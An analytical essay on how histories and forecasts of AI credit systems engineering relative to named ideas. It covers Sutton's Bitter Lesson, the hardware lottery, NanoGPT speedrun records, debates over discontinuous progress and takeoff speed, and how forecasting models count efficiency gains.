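David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that historians of technology pay too much attention to invention and too little to what people use and maintain. He cites the German army's heavy reliance on horses in the Second World War. A history of AI written this way would spend more time on checkpoints, schedulers and data pipelines. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, makes a related point about software, suggesting that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest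 connecting it to everything else. *The Model Is Not the Product* (MLSystems Book Newsletter, 2026) presents the 5% as an audit finding, but Sculley and colleagues offered it as a possibility. Lines of code are also a poor measure of contribution.

Secrecy can explain why histories favour ideas over engineering only if ideas leak more easily, because laboratories hide both. Outsiders credit DeepSeek for training in FP8, for example, though Patel and colleagues say that leading US laboratories did it first. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the architecture as well as the hardware. Ideas plausibly do leak more easily, since someone can pass on an idea in a sentence but needs code to pass on a good kernel.

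Conference norms probably matter more. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) observed that nearly every machine-learning conference asked for novel work, and that researchers usually took this to mean a new algorithm or model. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found that their claims of novelty mostly referred to a new method or theoretical result.

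*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) classified 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 by the research values they expressed. AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Abstracts show how researchers present their work, not what reviewers reject. Claims of novelty and efficiency also tended to appear together, so an author doesn't have to choose between them.

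### Evidence that engineering gets its due

The best counter-example is the software framework PyTorch. A table of heavily cited papers titled *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* includes the PyTorch paper and three of the milestones that histories usually name:

| Paper | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 54,053 |
| PyTorch | 2019 | 49,641 |
| InstructGPT, which applied RLHF to GPT-3 | 2022 | 18,387 |
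| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | 15,489 |

The PyTorch paper has 2.7 times as many citations as the RLHF paper and 3.2 times as many as the chain-of-thought paper. More broadly, *Science's golden oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025) reports that papers on AI, scientific software and research methods dominate the reference lists of current research. However, a citation may mean only that someone used the tool. *PyTorch* (2019) measured the tool's adoption by counting how often papers mentioned its name rather than how often they cited it.

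Engineering also wins prizes. Researchers at the Flatiron Institute worked out the best polynomial for each round of Muon's calculation and called the method Polar Express. It won an honourable mention at the 2026 ICLR, a leading AI conference, one of a handful among nearly 20,000 submissions, according to *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), published by the Simons Foundation, which runs the institute. But Polar Express fits the pattern of named work, and it had a clean mathematical answer that a paper could present.

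Systems researchers also have their own conference, MLSys, which began in 2018. DeepSeek presented *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* at ISCA, a computer-architecture conference, in 2025. The newsletter's author takes this venue as a sign of where the real innovation happened. It could equally help explain why histories give systems work less credit, because someone writing a history of AI is less likely to read hardware conference proceedings. High pay for infrastructure engineers is similarly ambiguous, since it reflects what employers value and is weak evidence of what historians write.

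Some published accounts include the infrastructure. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes the magazine's 1989 article, which credited the revival of neural networks to cheap memory and greater computer power as well as better learning methods. Hsu's history of AlexNet gives CUDA and ImageNet as much weight as the network and concludes that "each of these needed the other." The claim that histories leave out engineering is therefore too strong in general, though it fits short accounts better than careful ones.

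Even people who argue for the importance of systems can give named ideas special credit. Young (2025), in *What We Miss When We Talk About AI*, reports a lecture by Jingren Zhou, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, which sells computing infrastructure. Zhou credited "thousands of engineers solving enormous behind-the-scenes problems" but began by attributing the AI boom to data, powerful computers and transformers, the only specific invention of the three.

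### What a decisive study would need

Existing studies of influence mostly can't settle whether named ideas get too much credit. For example, *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) tracks named algorithms through the text of papers on language processing. Work without a name can't appear in its results, so the method is itself biased toward named ideas.

Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, propose a finer measure. They give each paper one unit of credit and have a language model divide it among sections, then paragraphs, then passages that discuss earlier work. If the methods section gets 40%, one of its paragraphs gets half of that, and a passage citing two papers gets a quarter of the paragraph's share, each cited paper receives 2.5%. Credit also passes to the papers that those papers cite.

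A comparison of the method with human judgments on 50 papers showed that how often a paper cites a source is a poor guide to the source's importance. Nobody has yet used the method to compare ideas with engineering. It would also give no credit to a kernel that researchers used through a library they didn't cite.

Engineering is under-credited only if it gets less credit than it contributed, so a fair test has to measure the two separately. The estimates for retraining GPT-2 offer a rough benchmark. Engineering accounts for 2.3× to 4.5× of a 74-fold to 600-fold fall in cost, or about 13–35% on a log scale. A history of that period that gave engineering a fifth of its pages would be hard to call unfair. But the benchmark comes from one small model, and it leaves out the engineering that made larger runs possible at all, which can't be measured as a speedup.

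## Does the bitter lesson leave engineering out

Engineers get even less space in the best-known theory of AI progress, Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), than in the histories. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a particular domain.

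### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge of the task one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

Sutton says that building human knowledge into AI systems always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that the gains later level off. Such methods also tend to get complicated, which makes them worse at using extra computation. Building in knowledge needn't conflict with relying on computation, but in practice it does, because researchers have limited time and become attached to one approach or the other.

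Suppose expert knowledge improves a chess program as much as ten times more computation would. If the price of computation halves every two years, a rival program that relies on search alone catches up in less than seven years, provided the program with expert knowledge gains nothing from cheaper computation.

Sutton gives four historical cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game.
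- **Go.** The same thing happened 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Computer vision.** Early programs looked for edges and other features that people had chosen. Modern neural networks build in only convolution (applying the same filter across the whole image) and a few similar assumptions.

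"The Bitter Lesson" mentions engineering only in passing. It says that the chess program had "special hardware and software", and that speech recognition improved when computation became cheap and "a means was found to put it to good use".

### From cheap chips to useful computation

Cheaper chips lead to better models only after people have figured out how to use them in a successful training run, and Sutton takes that work for granted.

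Sutton's premise about falling prices holds up well for arithmetic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton assumes that computing improves about a hundredfold in ten years. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate a 127-fold gain in speed for NVIDIA's chips, with the number format held fixed. But memory bandwidth took more than three years to double, so it grew at most about tenfold in ten years. A program that kept moving the same amount of data per operation could therefore have become only about ten times faster. Engineers got more speed from the chips by writing code that moves less data per operation.

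Buying the same number of chips doesn't guarantee the same amount of computation either. *Distributed Training Is a Systems Problem Not an ML Problem* quotes the researcher Yi Tay, who found that cluster quality varies so much between providers that how painful it will be to train a good model is "literally a lottery".

Sutton's essay contrasts computation with human knowledge, not with engineering. But some popular versions of the lesson rank engineering below computation. The venture capital firm a16z describes a choice between clever algorithms, clever engineering and brute-force compute, and recommends the last. This ranking is odd because raising a cluster's utilisation gives a company more useful compute, just as buying chips does.

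### Is the lesson false or just incomplete?

The strong version of the objection is that the lesson is false, and the weak version is that it is true but leaves out a cost. *A Better Lesson*, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks published within a week of Sutton's essay, came close to the strong version. Brooks pointed out that people design the networks, the training procedures and the labelled datasets. Image networks work so well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Chip designers also have to work out which shortcuts leave a network's results unchanged. Brooks concluded that AI still needs a great deal of human ingenuity, only in different places, and that a fair comparison would count the total cost.

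Total cost is the right standard, but Brooks doesn't show that knowledge-based methods would win by that standard. They would win only if engineering costs grew about as fast as computation got cheaper. If engineering doubled the price of useful computation in the chess example, the search program would still catch up, but two years later. Doubling is roughly right for GPT-4 and Gemini, since Cottier and colleagues put chips and staff at tens of millions of dollars each. Published utilisation figures have also stayed between 30% and 55% since 2019 while clusters grew enormously, so losses haven't grown faster than engineers could fix them.

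The strong version also overlooks that Sutton was arguing against building researchers' knowledge about the world into an agent. FlashAttention, for example, adds no knowledge of chess or grammar. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* separates a "soft" reading of the lesson, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. The need for engineering conflicts only with the hard reading.

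Developers can also reuse engineering across tasks. Horace He, who gave the talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*, helped create a PyTorch tool that makes models two to four times faster with one added line of code. The tool works on speech models as well as text models, while rules about pawn structure are useless outside chess. But many kernels have to be rewritten for new chips, while the pawn rules would still be correct.

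In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that, under the bitter lesson, researchers' hand-tuning works but scales much worse than computation. Sutton agreed. Systems engineering scales better than most hand-tuning because the same fix is worth more on a larger run. Saving 1% is worth $10,000 on a $1 million run and $1 million on a $100 million run. Larger runs also have harder problems that take more labour, but the savings can easily grow faster than the labour.

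This leaves the weak version, which I think is right. The lesson is good advice about which methods to work on, but a poor guide to what progress requires or who produced it.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues that engineering doesn't help all methods equally. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. If she is right, engineering can affect which method wins, contrary to another defence of Sutton, which holds that engineering serves whichever method scales best.

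Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that hardware first held back and later helped. Most of the algorithms behind deep networks existed decades before researchers widely accepted them, but ordinary processors (CPUs) were bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. The popular AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited programs that reason with logical rules, and Hooker thinks this helps explain why such programs dominated research for so long. Then researchers began to use graphics chips (GPUs). In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

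An A100 does 16 times as many operations per second in matrix multiplications as outside them, which complicates Sutton's idea of computation as one thing that keeps getting cheaper. A method that consists mostly of matrix multiplications therefore seems to use computation well, while one that needs other operations seems not to scale. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

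*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also shape hardware. When they write software for features that chip makers are only starting to offer, they create a market for more of those features. NVIDIA has adapted its chips to attention, for example by doubling the B300's speed on exponentials. But chip makers mostly do this for methods that are already popular. Hooker reports that a new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if people use it for more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that adapting chips to popular methods could lock the field into transformers at the expense of alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once.

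The hardware lottery can delay a better method without stopping it, provided that somebody keeps testing the method while it is losing. Suppose a new method costs 16 times as much per operation because it can't use the matrix circuits. It needs as many operations as the old method today, but its advantage grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. The new method would break even after compute had grown about 20,000-fold, which takes about six years at the recent rate of 5× a year. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, doubts that large laboratories will keep testing such a method. He says in the Sequoia Capital interview that they are too tied to their products to pursue work that makes results worse before it makes them better.

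### Did the transformer win a lottery?

The transformer appears to have been a better method than the LSTM, and not only a better fit for GPUs, which its designers built it to suit. Its lead in the number of operations needed doesn't depend on the chip. Forethought reports that Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation puts that lead at 91-fold at the scale of 2017, when the transformer was introduced.

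Hardware then widened the transformer's lead. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, so a chip can do a big matrix multiplication only by processing many texts in parallel. An H100 needs about 300 tokens in each multiplication to be fully used. A transformer can get them from one text, but an LSTM needs 300 texts. If each text has 1,000 tokens and 1,000 chips each hold a copy of the model, the LSTM would process 300 million tokens per step, compared with 4 million for Llama 3-70B. Cutting the texts into 100-token pieces would still leave 30 million tokens per step, and would make it harder for the model to learn connections across longer distances.

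This doesn't prove that LSTMs could never have competed. Gundlach and colleagues tested only small ones, and nobody knows how good LSTMs would be if thousands of people had spent the past nine years improving them. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### Better methods need working runs

Sutton recommends methods whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's does, but that advantage appears only once someone has made large runs work. Forethought cites a projection by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

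The same relationship roughly shows how much engineering contributes here. A developer with today's budget and much older software might have 6 to 17 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents imply that the transformer's lead over the LSTM would then be two to three times smaller. Efficiency studies would record that as slower algorithmic progress, even though the cause would be a lack of engineering.

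A good idea can also look bad if it comes before the compute it needs. The writer Gwern found old papers with the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, whose models did worse than slightly modified standard image networks because they lacked the data and compute. Gwern calls the lesson "bitter for both sides". Using more compute doesn't guarantee success either. Gwern once had high hopes for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs, but now considers it a waste of compute compared with making a standard model bigger. It is easier to tell which methods scale in hindsight than in advance.

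Getting a large run to work doesn't guarantee a good model. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes how Microsoft and OpenAI built a massive new supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4. OpenAI used the whole machine and spoke openly about how hard the training was, but Lockwood judges that the model wasn't very good, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. This counts against the hard reading of the lesson but not against Sutton, who never claimed that every method improves enough with scale to justify its cost.

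### What Sutton says about language models

People often cite the lesson to support scaling up language models, but Sutton has doubts about these models. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of the bitter lesson.

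By the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. Sutton said they had improved enormously by using more computation, but that relying on the internet, which is finite, will eventually hold them back. Sutton has a stake in this prediction, having founded the company Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that keep learning from experience. Sutton also said the lesson was never an argument against sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale with computation. The work of making them scale does not come up in either interview.

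Javed comes closest to discussing engineering when arguing against synthetic data, which developers generate to supplement human text. Javed asks who would produce it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation, and concludes that human expertise is the bottleneck. Large training runs also depend on engineers. K2-Horizon's software could restart a failed run automatically, but its developers deliberately left repeated failures for a person to handle. Training an agent on its own experience would also need chips, kernels and recovery from failures, so changing the source of the data wouldn't remove this bottleneck.

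The comparison is only partly accurate. People who design synthetic data need new expertise for each new subject, while the engineers who keep a cluster running can support training on any subject. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and needn't hold for the next 70.

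## Do many small gains mean smooth progress

Much of the engineering behind large models consists of small improvements, such as an attention kernel that runs 7% faster or a checkpoint schedule that wastes less time. One argument is that if AI improves through many small gains, no single one moves it far, so its abilities should grow smoothly and people should get some warning of what comes next.

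### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it is. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. The project calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

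AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found that 20 of them contained jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Only ten events clearly broke from a trend by more than a century of progress. These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain them. AlexNet's jump in image recognition was worth less than ten years, though the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison. Chess programs made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also from AI Impacts, gives as its chess example a 2007 jump worth a little over five years.

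The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend it is compared with and the measure used. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of explosive power.

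### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, argued in 2018 that AI will probably improve continuously. He expects that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one that has already changed the world greatly. His test for continuous progress is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thinks big jumps happen mainly in fields where few people work, and become rarer as those fields attract more people and money. In 2021, he said that within a few years it would be very surprising for one clever innovation to be worth as much as a fourfold increase in compute.

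Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that every system has a slightly worse predecessor, but denies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. For example, a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is almost worthless. Humans differ from chimpanzees by fairly few genes, but only humans build nuclear power plants. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage.

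They also disagreed about Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year and that DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above a 2012 one. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After some corrections, he revised this to roughly ten years, at the border of a moderate jump, and attributed it to how little anyone had previously invested in Go programs. Yudkowsky worried that people could choose a measure in hindsight that made the jump look small.

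### Why small gains might add up smoothly

The argument that many small gains mean smooth progress assumes that each gain is small, that gains arrive independently, and that they turn steadily into capability.

Many small gains produce smooth progress if they succeed or fail independently of each other. Suppose developers try 100 independent improvements a year, each with a 50% chance of making a system 3% more efficient. About 50 succeed, which makes the system 4.4 times as efficient. The number of successes will usually be between 40 and 60, for a yearly gain of 3.3 to 5.9 times. Now suppose that all 100 improvements work if a new chip arrives that year and fail if it doesn't, and that the chip has a 50% chance of arriving. The average number of successes is still 50, but the system either becomes 19 times as efficient or doesn't improve at all.

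### The record of the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good place to look for small gains, because every record comes with its code. METR used an AI coding tool to help classify all 77 records up to March 2026 by how hard the idea was to find:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading PyTorch |
| Moderate | An adaptation that needs expertise | Increasing the batch size in three phases |
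| Deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of an old one | Giving the model extra learned information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | Muon |

The full 31-fold speedup averages about 4.6% per record. Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21, and deep ideas and breakthroughs for only about 1.5. Imported ideas contributed far more than invented ones. Contributors spent the early months catching up with published research, and Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. About a third of the later records were inventions.

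This shows that most of the speedup didn't need new ideas, but a change that needs no new ideas can still be a big step. The 30% speedup from FlexAttention was as large as several average records combined. Gundlach's analysis addresses step size more directly. On the competition's second track, which trains larger models, the vast majority of records beat the previous one by a modest factor.

But most of the second track's progress came in essentially one step, when contributors brought over improvements from the first track that may each have been small.

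Progress on the first track was uneven too. The time fell from 45 minutes to about 3 in the first eight months, then barely changed over the next six. Between July 2025 and March 2026 it halved again. Only 36 people contributed, which may be too few for their successes to average out into a steady trend. A frontier lab has far more people working on more problems at once.

The records also leave out every idea that failed, so they can't show how much effort each gain took, or whether large gains were rare because people seldom tried for them. Contributors decide what goes into a record and sometimes combine several changes, so step sizes partly reflect how they submit their work.

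A more serious limitation is that the speedrun's models are tiny. Gundlach found no record-setting improvement whose advantage clearly grows with compute, so the competition is poor evidence about that type of change, which has mattered most in the longer history.

### Are the gains small?

Not every gain is small. In the longer history, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data account for 88%, on a log scale, of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

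Whether the transformer counts as a jump depends on the trend one compares it with. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents give it a 91-fold lead over the LSTM at the scale of 2017. The table converts this into years of progress at three different rates:

| Trend | Growth per year | Years that a 91-fold gain is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains other than the transformer | 1.23× | 22 |
| All efficiency gains | 2.1× | 6 |
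| All efficiency gains and growth in training compute | about 10× | 2 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, so it fits 2017 only loosely. At that rate, even the fourfold gain that would surprise Christiano equals only about ten months of compute growth, which is why big inventions may barely change the overall trend.

The 91-fold lead is also an extrapolation, and measurements from the time are no clearer. In the 2021 debate, Christiano read the original transformer paper as showing a roughly 100-fold saving in compute for English–German translation and 10-fold for English–French. A commenter who reworked the paper's figures calculated savings ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on the comparison.

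Large gains can also arrive gradually, because the transformer's lead grows with compute. If that lead rose tenfold between 2018 and 2025, as in an example Byrnes gives in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, efficiency would seem to improve by nearly 40% a year without any further invention. So a smooth curve is weak evidence that progress came from many small gains.

### Do gains arrive independently?

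Gains often depend on one another. A new chip can make a shorter number format worthwhile, which then requires new kernels and new training methods. The components of a transformer also work best together, so an improvement to one may help little until the others are in place.

Developers also release improvements in bundles, so users of a new model get them all on the same day. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that the field has produced more than 40 innovations, and lists 15 from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 alone.

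Dependence between gains doesn't necessarily produce large jumps. Engineers usually need time to exploit a new chip, which spreads out the gains. The first open-source large model trained in FP8 came more than two and a half years after NVIDIA introduced the H100's chip design. Competing laboratories also release models at different times, so the best available model improves more evenly than any one company's models do. Dependence makes progress less even than the simple argument predicts, but a bundle of gains worth a year of progress is still much smaller than a ten-year jump.

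### Does steady work give steady capability?

Steady improvement can lead to a sudden change when a technology has to pass a threshold before it is useful. Aeroplanes gained speed and range step by step after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly at least 1,600 miles without stopping. When a converted bomber did so in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean, though aircraft themselves had made no comparable jump that year.

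Text length in language models has a similar threshold. Byrnes explains that beyond a certain length, the original transformer's memory demands would have driven utilisation almost to zero. Grouped-query and latent attention made longer texts practical. YaRN gives a model trained mostly on short texts a good starting point for learning to handle long ones. DeepSeek used it to extend the text length V3 could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in 2,000 further training steps. Byrnes considers such techniques very important but couldn't find a way to express their value as an efficiency gain.

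Some of this enabling work makes progress look smoother, however. Meta nearly doubled the useful training time on 98,000 GPUs by restarting only the part of the cluster that failed. If nobody had solved that problem, larger clusters would have brought little benefit, and an eventual solution would have caused a jump. When engineers remove an obstacle before it stops progress, the trend continues and nobody notices a threshold.

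Capability can also change quickly without any obstacle. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an AI must get every one right. If its error rate per step falls from 4% to 2%, then to 1% and to 0.5%, its chance of finishing the task rises from 2% to 13%, 37% and 61%. A customer would find the tool useless at first and useful by the end, even though the error rate improved steadily.

Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear chain reaction is more extreme. If each round of reactions produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the number produced per round falls about 22,000-fold after 10,000 rounds. If each round produces 1.001 times as many, the number rises about 22,000-fold, although the two factors differ by only 0.2%. The analogy fits AI only if improvements in AI feed back into making further improvements, as they might once AI does most AI research.

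Christiano's strongest reply is that progress tends to be smoother on the measures many people are working to improve. The first aeroplanes suddenly made flight possible but did little for the travel industry until many people had spent years making them better. Developers and customers care about how much useful work an AI does for its cost, and a lot of money goes into improving that. A threshold can still produce a jump, but companies have a strong incentive to find products that are useful before the threshold is reached.

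### Byrnes's two schools

Byrnes uses the history of language models to address an older disagreement about how much room for improvement a machine-learning method usually has. One school holds that people who take up a method soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. Byrnes associates this view with Christiano, who suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, software tools and data and a big budget, could plausibly have reached nearly the state of the art in three years. The other school expects many improvements that take thousands of person-years to discover and together make the method orders of magnitude more efficient.

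Byrnes thinks the record favours the view that people approach the ceiling quickly, citing the modest gains in the core learning method since the transformer and the limit on how far engineers can optimise any fixed setup.

This leads Byrnes to expect a sudden takeoff, meaning a rapid rise to superhuman AI, if researchers discover a new type of AI to replace language models. He thinks its developers wouldn't need decades of small improvements to get most of its potential. He also expects it to need little computation and no large body of training data, so developers could test ideas much faster than they can today.

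Christiano accepts the same view of ceilings, without Byrnes's exception for new paradigms that are hard to discover, and expects a smoother transition. Their disagreement about takeoff therefore depends largely on whether such a paradigm exists, and counting small gains in language models can't settle that.

The evidence for a quick approach to the ceiling is also mixed. Published utilisation figures have changed little since 2019, which fits Byrnes's account of engineering. The speedrun fits it less well, because contributors made an already optimised program 31 times faster in under two years. But about 20× of that speedup came from ideas they borrowed or adapted, many of which other researchers had spent years developing. Developers of a new type of AI would have fewer ideas to borrow, so they might approach its ceiling more slowly than Byrnes expects.

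A commenter on Byrnes's post draws nearly the opposite conclusion about takeoff from the same research. The commenter argues that if software improvements run out after modest gains, AI systems that automate research will soon need more chips to keep improving, which would slow takeoff. Both conclusions can hold, because Byrnes is discussing how quickly developers reach a ceiling and the commenter is discussing how high it is. A new type of AI could improve suddenly and then stop well short of superhuman ability. Byrnes expects the ceiling to be high even on existing chips, but bases this on a theory of the future paradigm rather than on the record of language models. Byrnes also says that analogies of this kind aren't very strong evidence either way.

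## What it means for forecasts

Forecasters rarely model engineering separately. They usually include it in a rate of algorithmic progress, count it as growth in compute, or leave it out.

### Where engineering goes in the models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report was for years the best-known attempt to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra used the human brain and evolution to estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She then projected how fast that number would fall, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much developers would spend, to find the year when someone could afford the training run. Her median estimate was around 2050.

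Better utilisation could enter that calculation as cheaper computation, and a better method could enter as fewer operations. The calculation has no obvious place for the work of making a huge run possible, because it largely assumes that a developer who can pay for a run can also carry it out. Critics instead found an error in the efficiency rate. According to Epoch AI, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that Cotra's date may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. She had lowered her estimate partly because developers can tune systems to do well on benchmarks.

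The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds its model around effective compute. Software efficiency in that model grows with research effort, which depends on coding labour, on the compute available for experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. A user could enter a faster kernel as more compute or as better software, and an unwary one might do both. Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the model to eight parameters in February 2026 and got 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notas de investigación*. Many people have since moved to earlier dates, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

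Some forecasts don't model the inputs to AI progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes about half the time, and forecasters extend the curve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says she did this in January 2026 and guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and she decided that her guess was much too low. The curve includes the effect of engineering but doesn't show it separately, so a forecaster who extends the curve can't count engineering twice, but also gets no warning if gains from engineering run out.

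### A gain counted twice

Suppose a laboratory raises its utilisation from 20% to 50% over five years, or about 1.2× a year, and the number of operations in its largest run grows 5× a year. The 5× already includes the 1.2×, because chips that idle less do more operations. If better methods also cut the operations needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute grows 15× a year.

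Now suppose a forecaster measures progress in chip time instead. The chip time needed for a given result falls 3.6× a year, because it combines the 3× and the 1.2×. The forecaster calls this algorithmic progress and multiplies it by the 5×:

| Year | Utilisation | Effective compute, gain counted once | Effective compute, gain counted twice | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 1 | – |
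| 1 | 24% | 15 | 18 | 1.2× |
| 3 | 35% | 3,375 | 5,832 | 1.7× |
| 5 | 50% | 759,000 | 1,890,000 | 2.5× |

At 15× a year, the laboratory would make up an error of 2.5× in four months. If the forecaster instead credited engineers with a 1.5-fold recovery every year, as in Byrnes's example of a growing cluster, the overestimate would reach 7.6× and the forecast would be nine months early. Either error is small next to the uncertainty in the efficiency rate itself, since the error bars on the estimates Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

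If utilisation kept growing 1.2× a year for another five years, it would reach 124%, which is impossible. Growth in operations would have to slow from 5× to about 4.2× a year before then, unless the laboratory bought more chips to make up for it.

### Running out of room

Beam's pretraining gives a rough idea of how much systems engineering could still gain. Its chips ran at 21% utilisation, and reaching the practical limit of about 80% would give a 3.8× gain. Raising its goodput from 77% to 100% would give another 1.3×. It used mostly 16-bit numbers, and no format can be shorter than one bit, so shorter numbers could add at most 16× if speed rose in exact proportion. Together, these gains multiply to about 80×, which is less than three years of growth in frontier training compute at 5× a year.

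Nobody expects useful training with one-bit numbers throughout. If Beam's developers got the 2.8× speedup that NVFP4 allows when 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16, the total would be about 14×, worth about 20 months. But these ceilings apply only to a fixed set of chips, and engineers must also keep offsetting the losses that come with bigger clusters.

Progress also slows if each gain takes more work than the last. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR found no sign of this over the latest doubling of speed. A 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour both when the record was three minutes and when it was a minute and a half. Two prolific contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that their own tools and intuitions had improved. METR doubts that the labour needed per improvement would stay this stable over a wider range.

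In the same data, an original change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% gain as one copied from elsewhere. Frontier laboratories have less to copy, so their gains may take more effort. Followers can copy more, but they often lack the know-how to keep large runs from failing, which is a reason to expect them to catch up more slowly than efficiency trends suggest. That gap in know-how has little bearing on how fast the leaders progress.

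### Engineering as work for AI

The main reason to expect faster progress is that much engineering is easy to score. Engineers can check a kernel's output for correctness and time how fast it runs. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need little novelty, and much kernel work fits that description.

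Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early success. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%, so the kernel must have taken only about a twentieth of the run. It also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32.5%.

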